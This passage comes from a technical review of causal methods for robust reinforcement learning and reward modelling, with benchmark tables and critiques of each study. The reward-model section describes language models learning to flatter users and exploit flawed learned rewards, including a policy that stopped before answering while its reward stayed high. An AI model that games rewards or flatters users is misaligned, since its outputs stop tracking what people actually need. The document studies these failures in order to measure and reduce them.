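| CarType | Trucks are slow and motorcycles fast | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 0.77 | 1.03 ± 0.02 |
| Lift | The cube is green on the left and red on the right | 0.58 ± 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.98 ± 0.04 |
| Stack | The cube and the plate are on the same side | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.77 ± 0.20 |
| Wipe | The slant of the dirty patch matches the cube's side | 0.16 ± 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.85 ± 0.12 |
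| Door | A near door has a low handle and a far one a high handle | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

The six other methods include training with noisy or adversarial states, learning invariant features, and another way of generating synthetic data. RSC-SAC beat all of them on every task, often by a wide margin, and still averaged 0.98 in the training environments. A task's training and test scores differed by an average of 0.60 for SAC and 0.12 for RSC-SAC. This is some of the best evidence that causal structure can make a policy's returns steadier.

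Evidence about across-condition variance is still limited because each task has only one held-out condition. The other kinds of spread did not consistently shrink. For example, in the training environment for Brightness, the reported spread was 0.31 for RSC-SAC and 0.09 for SAC.

The tests also suit the method unusually well, because most of them do almost exactly what it does, which is swap one number between two states. When the Lift task had random noise added instead, RSC-SAC kept up with methods designed for noise at the lower noise level. At the higher level, it scored 0.44 and plain SAC scored 0.46. None of the rival methods trained in an environment that already contained the reversed combinations, such as busy roads in the evening. If a simulator can produce these combinations, designers may not need to construct them artificially.

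When Ding and colleagues removed the graph from the method, the score on Behavior fell from 1.02 to 0.51. Removing the swapping instead lowered it to 0.66. On Crossing, where SAC already did fairly well, the same changes lowered the score from 1.04 to 0.87 and 0.96, respectively. They also tried a penalty that pushes SAC's networks to use fewer inputs. This helped when the spurious feature was irrelevant to the task, like the cube's colour in Lift, but not when both features mattered, like the positions of the cube and the plate in Stack. Deleting one of those positions would make the task impossible, so the policy has to use both without relying on a correlation between them.

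Ding and colleagues warn that swapping also sometimes breaks a real causal link. For example, if a robot's state includes both the angle of its arm and the position of its hand, changing only one can produce a state that is physically impossible. The method worked well when it altered between 20 and 70 per cent of the data. At 1 per cent it gave no robustness, and above 80 per cent it did badly in both the training and test environments. They tested it only on inputs of up to 110 numbers, and leave images to future work.

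### A learned mask for drones

Limiting a policy to causal features is harder when it works from images, because the scene isn't already divided into separate variables. Zhuang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection*, attempt this for groups of drones that steer by depth cameras. They first tested an existing method that had trained eight simulated drones to avoid one another. The drones reached their goals 90.6 per cent of the time with one extra drone-shaped obstacle and 88.3 per cent with four. With cubes, which the drones had never encountered, the success rate was 83.2 per cent for one and 67.8 per cent for four.

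Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the policy relied on the shape of the obstacles, when only their distance should matter. That is plausible, although a cube may also be harder to fly around than a drone.

Zhuang and colleagues use a network that compresses each depth image into a set of channels, then applies a mask that multiplies each channel by 0 or 1 before the policy uses it. The network learns which channels to keep from the reward and from a requirement that an image and an altered copy of it give consistent results. The team reports higher success rates than earlier methods with unfamiliar backgrounds and obstacles.

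The mask can work only if different channels capture different things. If one channel mixes an obstacle's distance with its shape, keeping it lets the policy keep relying on shape, while dropping it loses the distance. Reward alone is also not enough to identify which channels to drop while every obstacle is a drone. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying non-causal features requires data from several domains. The altered images presumably supply some of that variation. If so, the result depends on whether the alterations resemble the changes the drones will encounter.

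### Twelve test conditions in CausalWorld

One held-out condition per task is too few to measure variance across conditions. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) provides a benchmark with more. A simulated three-fingered robot has to move blocks into a target shape, and its score is the fraction of the target that the blocks fill. Experimenters can set the mass and size of a block, its starting position, the goal, the friction of the floor and many other variables. Each variable has one range of values for training and a separate range for testing.

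The benchmark has twelve test protocols of 200 episodes each. Some change one variable and others change several, and five of the twelve use values from the test ranges. A researcher can run one trained policy under all twelve and calculate the variance of its average scores.

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents without any causal method, using PPO, SAC and a third algorithm with five seeds for each setting. In the pushing task, agents trained with a fixed goal did poorly when the goal moved, while agents trained with varied goals coped well. Agents trained with every variable changing at once learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. Such an agent would probably have very low variance across the twelve protocols because it would do poorly on all of them.

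*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tests a method called CausalCF on the benchmark. CausalCF trains a separate network to predict how the scene would have developed if the goal or the block's mass had been different. It summarizes the causal structure with a list of numbers from inside that network, rather than with a learned graph. It attaches this list to every observation the agent receives and updates the list from time to time.

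They compared the full method with a version that never updates the list, with SAC trained on varied goals, and with SAC trained in an unchanging environment. On a pushing task, the full method did at least as well as all three in 10 of the 12 protocols. They then gave the list learned from pushing to a new agent that had to lift the block, and it did at least as well as SAC with varied goals in 8 of the 12. Chance could explain this second result, since a fair coin gives at least eight heads in twelve tosses about one time in five, and ties here also count as successes.

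He and colleagues report the scores only in a bar chart, without the number of seeds or any measure of spread, so the variance across protocols can't be calculated precisely. All the agents did worse in the protocols that used the test ranges and in those that moved the block's starting position. CausalCF raised many of the scores, but its performance still depended on the conditions.

CausalCF may also have scored higher simply because it was better at pushing in general. By the end of training, it filled more than 90 per cent of the target, while SAC with varied goals filled about 80 per cent. It also had help from an already trained agent, which generated the data for the prediction network.

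It is also unclear what the attached list contributes. The list appears to stay the same from one update to the next, whatever block is on the table. If so, the agent can't use it to detect that the current block is heavy. Attaching a fixed list of random numbers to another agent's observations would show whether the list's content matters, but He and colleagues did not include this comparison.

CausalWorld also differs from the lamp problem because its twelve protocols mostly measure how well an agent handles unfamiliar values of causal variables. Mass, size and friction affect what happens when a finger pushes a block, so a policy that ignored them would do worse. A policy could do well on these protocols and still rely on an irrelevant feature such as the lamp.

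### When the graph is wrong

A learned graph usually contains some mistakes. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of how much they matter. In its tasks, the agent receives a description of its goal, and a hidden variable, such as an object's shape, affects both the goal and the rest of the scene. The method learns a graph much as RSC-SAC does, by predicting the next state and penalising unnecessary links. It uses the graph both to filter the state and as an input to the policy.

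Wang and colleagues tested policies on three robot tasks with ten seeds. In the tests, the object to lift was a sphere instead of a cube, the table to wipe had more friction, and the blocks to stack had new shapes and colours, with an immovable black block in the way. They also trained a version of DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph. These are success rates in per cent for some of the methods:

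| Method | Source of the graph | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 23.8 ± 11.4 | 21.5 ± 12.3 | 25.7 ± 12.6 |
| ICIN | Assumes access to the true graph | 90.1 ± 7.4 | 78.4 ± 13.5 | 61.5 ± 13.0 |
| CDL | Learned, 89.9% accurate | 77.6 ± 12.9 | 62.7 ± 10.0 | 59.9 ± 12.4 |
| GRADER | Learned, 82.3% accurate | 88.9 ± 13.2 | 81.6 ± 9.1 | 86.9 ± 8.8 |
| DSAP | Learned, 93.7% accurate | 94.6 ± 8.6 | 96.9 ± 9.3 | 89.9 ± 11.3 |
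| DSAP, wrong graph | Supplied by the researchers | 77.4 ± 9.5 | 75.6 ± 11.2 | 81.3 ± 4.6 |

Using the wrong graph lowered DSAP's performance by 9 to 21 percentage points, so the graph's content matters. But even with the wrong graph, DSAP did about three times as well as SAC. At least 70 per cent of its advantage over SAC on each task therefore came from something other than a correct graph. Wang and colleagues note that SAC struggles with these tasks because rewards are very rare, which makes the tasks hard to learn at all and has little to do with distributional shift.

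A more accurate graph did not always produce a better policy. CDL's graph was more accurate than GRADER's, but CDL did worse on all three tasks. ICIN, which assumes the true graph is available, did much worse than DSAP on two of them. How a method uses its graph seems to matter at least as much as how accurate the graph is.

If the figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds, DSAP's lead over GRADER is convincing only for wiping, because the difference for lifting and stacking is about one standard error or less. The results also show no sign that a correct graph reduces seed variance. In stacking, the spread was 11.3 points with the learned graph and 4.6 with the wrong one. Each task has only one shifted test, as in the study by Ding and colleagues.

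Wang and colleagues say that their wrong graph introduced redundant and spurious links. A graph with real links missing could well be worse, because a policy can learn to ignore a useless input but can't recover one that it never receives. For example, a mask that hid the two speeds in CartPole would withhold inputs the policy needs. Wang and colleagues attribute CDL's weaker results partly to this kind of loss, since CDL strictly removes variables that its graph marks as unconnected, but they did not test this by restoring the missing variables.

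### When a useful feature is not a cause

Even a correct causal graph can lead designers to discard useful information. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, in another experiment from the paper that introduced CausalPPO. A policy must choose doses for patients whose sensitivity to the drug is hidden. It learns from the recorded decisions of a doctor who misjudges that sensitivity. The records also include a noisy measurement that rises and falls with sensitivity but doesn't affect the outcome.

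A policy that used this measurement earned an average reward of 0.70, and one that ignored it earned 0.43. Results were similar for setting prices and targeting advertisements. The researchers call the first policy causal because the measurement helps correct for the hidden variable. But the measurement doesn't cause the reward, so a rule that kept only causal features would remove it.

The measurement was equally reliable in training and testing. If it had become noise in the test, like the eight extra numbers in CartPole, relying on it would have been a mistake. A graph of one environment can show that a feature is not a cause, but it cannot show whether the feature's link to the hidden variable will hold in other environments.

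The warehouse designers face the same choice about the hum of the dock's transformer. They could train one policy with a microphone and one without, then compare them in several warehouses set aside for this decision.

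## Removing spurious cues from a learned reward

Masks, graphs and penalties on a policy leave the reward unchanged, so they can't help the robot whose reward comes from a light sensor. Similarly, language models often train on rewards from a reward model, which developers fit to human preferences, so a spurious cue in those preferences can become part of the goal.

### Fitting scores to preferences

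A person reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, then picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a network to give every answer a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

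If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, people should choose that answer 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

This loss falls whenever the network predicts the choices better, whether or not its predictions are based on the reasons for those choices. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that people may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, or favour an answer that flatters them. Neat formatting can also sway them. Collecting more preferences doesn't help if the new ones contain the same bias.

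Suppose two answers are equally good, but one opens with "Yes, you are right", and people choose it four times in five. The loss is then lowest when the phrase adds $\ln 4$, about 1.39, to the score.

### How training amplifies a cue

Developers next train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A phrase that adds $\ln 4$ to the reward therefore has its odds multiplied by $4^{1/\beta}$.

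If the model originally used the phrase in half its answers, it will use it in 80 per cent of them at $\beta = 1$, 94 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$, and all but about one in a million at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a moderate human preference can lead the model to use the phrase in nearly every answer.

Tien, He and colleagues gave early systematic evidence of the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their learned rewards predicted held-out preferences with very little error, but policies trained on them performed badly. Optimisation drove the policies into situations unlike the preference data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and hidden variables made this worse. A reward model's accuracy on held-out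 pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy trained on it will perform.

### Making scores independent of a named cue

Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. They sort answers into groups by the value of a suspected cue, such as length, and penalise differences between the groups' scores:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

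$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds the function in a family of smooth functions whose average differs most between two groups, and squares that difference. This method penalises differences in score between groups, such as short and long answers, whereas V-REx penalises differences in error between environments.

A reward model that ignores length will pass this test if length is unrelated to quality. But passing does not prove that a model ignores length, because it could overrate long answers on one subject and underrate them on another. If long answers are better on average, the penalty also discards part of the quality signal by forcing both groups to have the same scores. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that compares chosen answers only with chosen answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones, because the language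 model is usually meant to produce answers like the chosen ones.

They tested both versions on flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80 per cent probability and to the rejected one with 20 per cent. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards with PPO and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. The model trained on the standard reward used the phrase in all 50 answers on 92.7 per cent of prompts. The figure was 62.6 per cent with the penalty applied across all answers, and 19.8 per cent with it applied separately to chosen and rejected answers.

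The improvement may be much smaller than it looks, because the measure excludes cases where the model used the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the phrase, a result of 19.8 per cent would mean that about 97 per cent of answers still contained it. Prompts surely differ, so the true rate is probably lower, but it can't be determined from the published figure. The user's suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so the experiment measured the model's tendency to use a phrase, not its willingness to agree with someone who is wrong.

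A test on reviews is easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues altered three data sets so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained language models to label reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per data set, with the average size of the bias in brackets. A bias of zero means that mentioning the concept does not push the model towards either label.

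| Reviews | Standard reward | Penalty across all answers | Penalty within chosen and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% (13.9) | 97.7% (3.8) | 98.6% (0.6) |
| IMDB | 73.9% (18.2) | 88.0% (11.7) | 57.6% (6.2) |
| Amazon | 67.0% (9.9) | 65.3% (2.3) | 82.4% (1.8) |

Both penalties reduced bias on all three data sets, but neither was reliably more accurate. On the IMDB film reviews, the version with the least bias was the less accurate of the two and only slightly better than chance. Bias alone is a poor basis for choosing between them, because a model that guesses at random has no bias.

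In a further test, the penalties reduced the influence of race, gender and age on a model's decisions about people. The researchers first had to list demographic terms and sort them into 60 groups. The method can only remove cues that someone has thought of, which is a limitation of all these experiments.

### Generating pairs that differ in quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid listing cues by listing the qualities that ought to matter instead. Their method, CROME, creates extra training pairs with the help of another language model:

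1. The helper model identifies qualities that should decide between the answers, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one of these respects, or a weak answer to make it better, and changes as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair with a known winner.
3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
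4. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The third step deals with cues that nobody has named. A long, careful answer about photosynthesis and a short, careless one are equally useless to someone who asked about income tax. If the reward model still prefers the long one, it must be responding to something other than how well the answer meets the request. The loss discourages this with a second term:

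$$-\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)\big]$$

The tie term is smallest when the two scores are equal. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. This is encouraging if each rewrite changes only one quality, but making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Attaching the rewritten pairs to unrelated questions is partly meant to correct for this.

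### Measuring whether an answer fits its question

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat an answer as a mixture of a part that responds to the prompt and a part unrelated to it, such as padding or a flattering tone. Their method, CARP, estimates the first part by trying to recover the prompt from the answer.

They took 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a simple linear decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. The four answers have the prompt in common but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. Its squared error, $s(x,y)$, is low when the answer closely reflects the prompt. CARP adds the difference in error to the Bradley–Terry loss:

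$$-\log \sigma\big( (r_w - r_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l) \big)$$

With enough data, the reward model should learn the ordinary score minus $k \cdot s(x,y)$, so answers lose points for straying from the prompt.

In a test on 300 examples, the decoder fit the original answer better than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7 per cent of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. The error therefore measures relevance rather than correctness, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP may reward an answer that is on topic but false. The error can also penalise a safe refusal, because refusing a dangerous request departs from the prompt. The researchers switch the extra term off in the most extreme cases, but accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent with a large base model and from 83.2 to 79.1 per cent with a small one.

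Both CROME and CARP report accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. These are averages over its four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning) for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Google's Gemma-2 language models:

| Method and model size | Standard reward model | RRM | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROME, 9 billion parameters | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
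| CROME, 2 billion | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| CARP, 9 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| CARP, 2 billion | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% |

The two studies used different training data, so only comparisons within a row are fair. RRM is an earlier method that also has a causal motivation and adds artificial pairs. Neither study compared its method with a robust but non-causal alternative, such as averaging several reward models. CARP's lead over RRM also depends on how the scores are averaged. If every pair counts equally, instead of every category, CARP is still ahead with the larger model (86.8 per cent against 85.9) but behind with the smaller one (74.5 against 75.5).

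Much of CROME's advantage came from safety questions, where accuracy with the larger model rose from 69.3 to 84.1 per cent. This gain may simply have come from the safety judgements of the helper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker helper, Gemma-3-27B, and CROME still beat RRM by 2.6 percentage points. This result makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the weaker helper was still three times the size of the reward model.

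In the repeat, the researchers also reworded the test material or added irrelevant text without changing the meaning. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points for the standard reward model, 17.9 for RRM and 17.3 for CROME. CROME was therefore only slightly steadier than RRM, and most of its lead on the altered material was already present on the original.

Both studies tested their reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, rather than by training a language model on the reward. With 32 answers, CROME's pick beat the standard reward model's pick 45 per cent of the time and lost 22 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With eight answers, CARP raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 48.3 to 49.9 per cent after a correction for length, while the uncorrected rate stayed at 41.0. Selection tests a reward model less severely than training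 does, because it can only choose among answers that the original model already writes. Repeated updates can move a model towards answers it would almost never have written, which is where Tien and colleagues found the failures.

### Splitting the representation in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* does include that further training. Its method, CausalRM, takes the list of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and answer, compresses it into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512, and computes the reward from the causal part alone.

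A penalty also limits how much information each part of the split can carry. A decoder must be able to rebuild the original list from the two parts together, so that neither becomes empty. An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary fail.

This objective does not directly separate causes from cues. If people tend to choose long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the loss favors encoding length in the causal part and the adversary favors removing it from the other part. The paper proves that the method can identify the right factors under certain conditions, including enough variation in the data. It is uncertain whether ordinary preference data meet those conditions, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

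In one experiment, the researchers added a stock opening to 80 per cent of chosen answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones during training. In the test, they added it to both kinds equally often. Accuracy on held-out answers from the same source fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with training on clean data. InfoRM, which compresses the representation without splitting it, lost 4.0 points. CausalRM was little affected by a cue that did predict people's choices in training, although the objective alone does not explain why.

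### Steady scores and steady policies

The researchers also measured sensitivity to length. They grouped chosen answers to mathematics problems by length, averaged the predicted reward within each group, and took the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty applied to length, and 0.12 for ODIN, another method designed to remove length bias. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

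A standard deviation of 0.03 shows that the score hardly depends on length, at least for answers to problems like those in training. A language model trained on this reward may still not perform equally well in new conditions. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a standard deviation of zero, but the language model could learn nothing from it.

The paper's results for trained policies are more relevant. The researchers used PPO to train a mathematical language model on each reward, then tested it on five problem sets from outside the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three runs, with the mean and standard deviation across the five sets.

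| Reward model | Algebra222 | GSM-Hard | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 80.2 | 54.5 | 82.4 | 93.6 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 13.5 |
| Standard | 89.6 | 50.3 | 88.0 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 83.1 | 16.6 |
| InfoRM | 60.4 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 |
| GoalRM | 95.1 | 70.1 | 88.4 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 9.6 |
| CausalRM | 97.3 | 71.0 | 89.1 | 96.5 | 93.9 | 89.6 | 9.7 |

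Training on the standard reward raised mean accuracy but lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard, so performance became less even. Training on CausalRM produced a higher mean, a better worst case and a much smaller spread. This is some of the most direct evidence that a causal reward model can make a policy's performance more consistent across conditions.

But GoalRM did almost as well without any causal methods. It trains the reward model's internal representation to distinguish answers that lead towards a good result from those that don't. It achieved about five-sixths of CausalRM's gain in mean accuracy over the standard reward, and all of the reduction in spread. The benefit may therefore come from a better representation rather than from causal methods specifically.

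The reduction also depends entirely on GSM-Hard. Across the other four test sets, the standard deviation is 2.8 points for the standard reward and 3.2 for CausalRM. Five test sets of unequal difficulty are too few to measure variance across conditions well, because a single hard set can determine the result.

InfoRM has the smallest spread and by far the lowest accuracy. Its policy often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high, which is a clear case of training against a flawed reward. This is also another case where variance is low because the policy fails nearly everywhere.

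CausalRM's advantage over GoalRM was also modest in open-ended conversation. On prompts outside the training data, a judge model preferred the CausalRM policy's answer 32 per cent of the time and the GoalRM policy's 18 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

A robot's designers may have demonstrations of a task instead of preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain those demonstrations, but it can also pick up spurious cues. If most of the experts happen to take the same corridor to the dock, the learned reward may assign value to the corridor itself.

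Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert as a separate environment and apply the slope penalty from invariant risk minimisation. In the simplest version of their method, the penalty for expert $e$ is

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert } e}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi] \big\|^2$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the features that determine the reward. The first average comes from the expert's demonstrations, and the second from the behaviour that the learned reward would produce. The penalty is small only if one reward accounts for every expert reasonably well, so a habit peculiar to one group should lose influence.

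The first test of the penalised reward used a grid where three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, with many more demonstrations of one route than of the others. The ordinary method overfitted to the demonstrated paths. The penalised reward accounted for the different routes and gave better guidance towards the goal.

For larger problems, Ovinnikov and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a second network learns to tell the experts' behaviour from the policy's, and its output supplies the reward. They learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each. They then altered the simulated physics in four ways (body mass, joint range, motor range and surface friction), trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards, and scored those policies with the true reward.

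The paper reports each result separately. The table below gives the mean true return over the four alterations, with the standard deviation across them in brackets.

| Robot | AIRL | AIRL with a smoothness penalty | AIRL with the invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 611 (460) | 518 (532) | 1,409 (769) |
| Walker | −3 (1) | 3,200 (257) | 3,974 (207) |
| Hopper | 78 (43) | 3,006 (353) | 3,104 (209) |
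| HalfCheetah | 2,259 (186) | 4,379 (178) | 4,585 (115) |
| Humanoid | 3,144 (1,684) | 1,061 (581) | 4,154 (911) |

The invariance penalty gave the highest mean for every robot. The smoothness penalty, which only stops the reward from changing too abruptly and has no causal content, achieved at least 80 per cent of the invariance penalty's gain on Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah. It did worse than no penalty on Ant and Humanoid, where the invariance penalty's advantage is large.

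The invariance penalty gives a smaller spread between conditions than the smoothness penalty for three robots and a larger one for the other two. The reductions are between 50 and 144 points, while the reported variation within a single condition is often several hundred. With only five seeds, chance could easily account for these reductions. Plain AIRL looks steadiest on Walker and Hopper because it learned almost nothing.

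The comparison also favours the invariance penalty because Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four non-zero strengths for it and two for the smoothness penalty, choosing the strength of each separately for each robot. The best of four attempts will tend to look better than the best of two. However, the invariance penalty made no significant difference while the rewards were being learned under the original physics. It helped only after the physics changed, as one would expect if it had removed something specific to the original demonstrations.

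These experiments test the reward rather than a fixed policy, since every altered robot could learn again. They suggest that an invariant reward is a better basis for retraining. Without retraining, a robot on a new floor might do no better than before.

### When the reward is correct

Removing every spurious cue from a reward would not guarantee good performance in new conditions. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even with a perfectly specified reward, and a language model may learn methods that work only on familiar kinds of problem.

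Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 language models with a reward for correct final answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. They gathered 44,785 problems from four benchmarks and trained on 2,000 that were close together in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. They tested on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. The table shows each model's change in accuracy from before this training, in percentage points.

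| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Training helped most on nearby problems and reduced accuracy on the most distant ones. The losses are uncertain, because a difference of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80. The steady decline in benefit with distance, which appears in both models, is more convincing. The change in accuracy after training was 6 points more favourable on the nearest problems than on the farthest for the smaller model, and nearly 10 points for the larger. The apparent effect of distance may partly reflect a change of subject, because one of the four benchmarks consists of healthcare questions.

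This would not have shown up on an ordinary test set. On each of the four benchmarks, Chen and colleagues compared a model trained on the official training problems with one trained directly on the test problems. The two models' test scores differed by about one percentage point or less, so doing well on unseen problems of the same kind revealed little about how the models would handle different kinds of problems.

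In another test, they changed a mathematical rule in each problem, such as requiring addition before multiplication, and told the model to use the new rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the smaller one. In the example they examined, the model used the normal order of operations despite the instruction. They did not report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning, so the weakness may have been there already.

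The choice of training problems did affect performance. Chen and colleagues trained separate models on five levels of difficulty, using the same reward rule for each, and tested them on an equal mixture of all five. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best. Models trained on hard problems could usually solve easy ones too, but those trained on easy problems struggled with harder ones.

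## Changing the training environments instead

Chen and colleagues trained language models on harder problems without changing the reward rule, and the models generalised better. The designers of the warehouse robot could also change its training environments. For example, they could build a simulator, hang the lamp away from the dock in half of the simulated warehouses, and train with ordinary PPO. This requires no causal graph, mask or penalty, so a causal method is worth using only if it performs better.

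### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training on environments drawn at random from a fixed, varied distribution. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks settings $\theta$, such as the lamp's position or the friction of the floor. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return over the distribution $\Lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

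Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under settings $\theta$. Tobin and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017. According to *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the hope was that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look like one more variation.

A policy can fail in a new environment even if the randomised range covers that environment's settings, because a setting can be inside the range and still be very rare. By the earlier theorem on average-return training, a robot can fail in every warehouse with a misplaced lamp and still count as near-optimal if such warehouses are rare enough. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) is therefore too optimistic in claiming that a policy will be able to perform in a new environment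 if the range covers its settings.

*GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pendulum, either with fixed physics or with the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response times randomly rescaled by up to 10 per cent every ten episodes. In 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics, the policy trained with fixed physics had an average return of 440, and the one trained with randomised physics averaged 643. The reported spread also rose, from 176 to 232, although it fell slightly as a share of the mean. This spread combines differences between episodes with differences between physical settings, so it can't show whether randomised training made the policy's average return vary less from one setting to another.

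### Training where regret is highest

Rare failures barely affect an average, but they can determine a maximum. Regret-based training uses an adversary that chooses whichever mixture of environments, or levels, gives the current policy the highest regret. The goal is a policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret over the mixture $\Lambda$. A robot that fails only in the rare warehouses with a misplaced lamp has a low average regret, but an adversary would pick only those warehouses, where its regret is about 1.

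The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows what this objective guarantees. Suppose that training finds a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Then its average return on the true goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, whatever mixture of levels it later meets, as long as those levels belong to the space the adversary could choose from. The proof is short:

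$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\leq\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\leq\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture. The last step holds because a policy that can observe which level it is in can act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound grows by its shortfall.

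A mixture can consist of a single level, so the policy's regret in every level is between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The variance of its regret across levels therefore can't exceed $\varepsilon^2/4$. Its returns may still vary widely if the levels differ in difficulty.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, two of which concern the training levels. First, the adversary must be able to reach distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy lowers the reward. If the simulator can only place lamps over docks, no level will reveal that the robot is seeking lamps instead of docks. Second, the reward must be correct in those levels. If the reward came from a light sensor, a robot parked under a misplaced lamp would have no measured regret, so nothing would lead the adversary to pick that warehouse.

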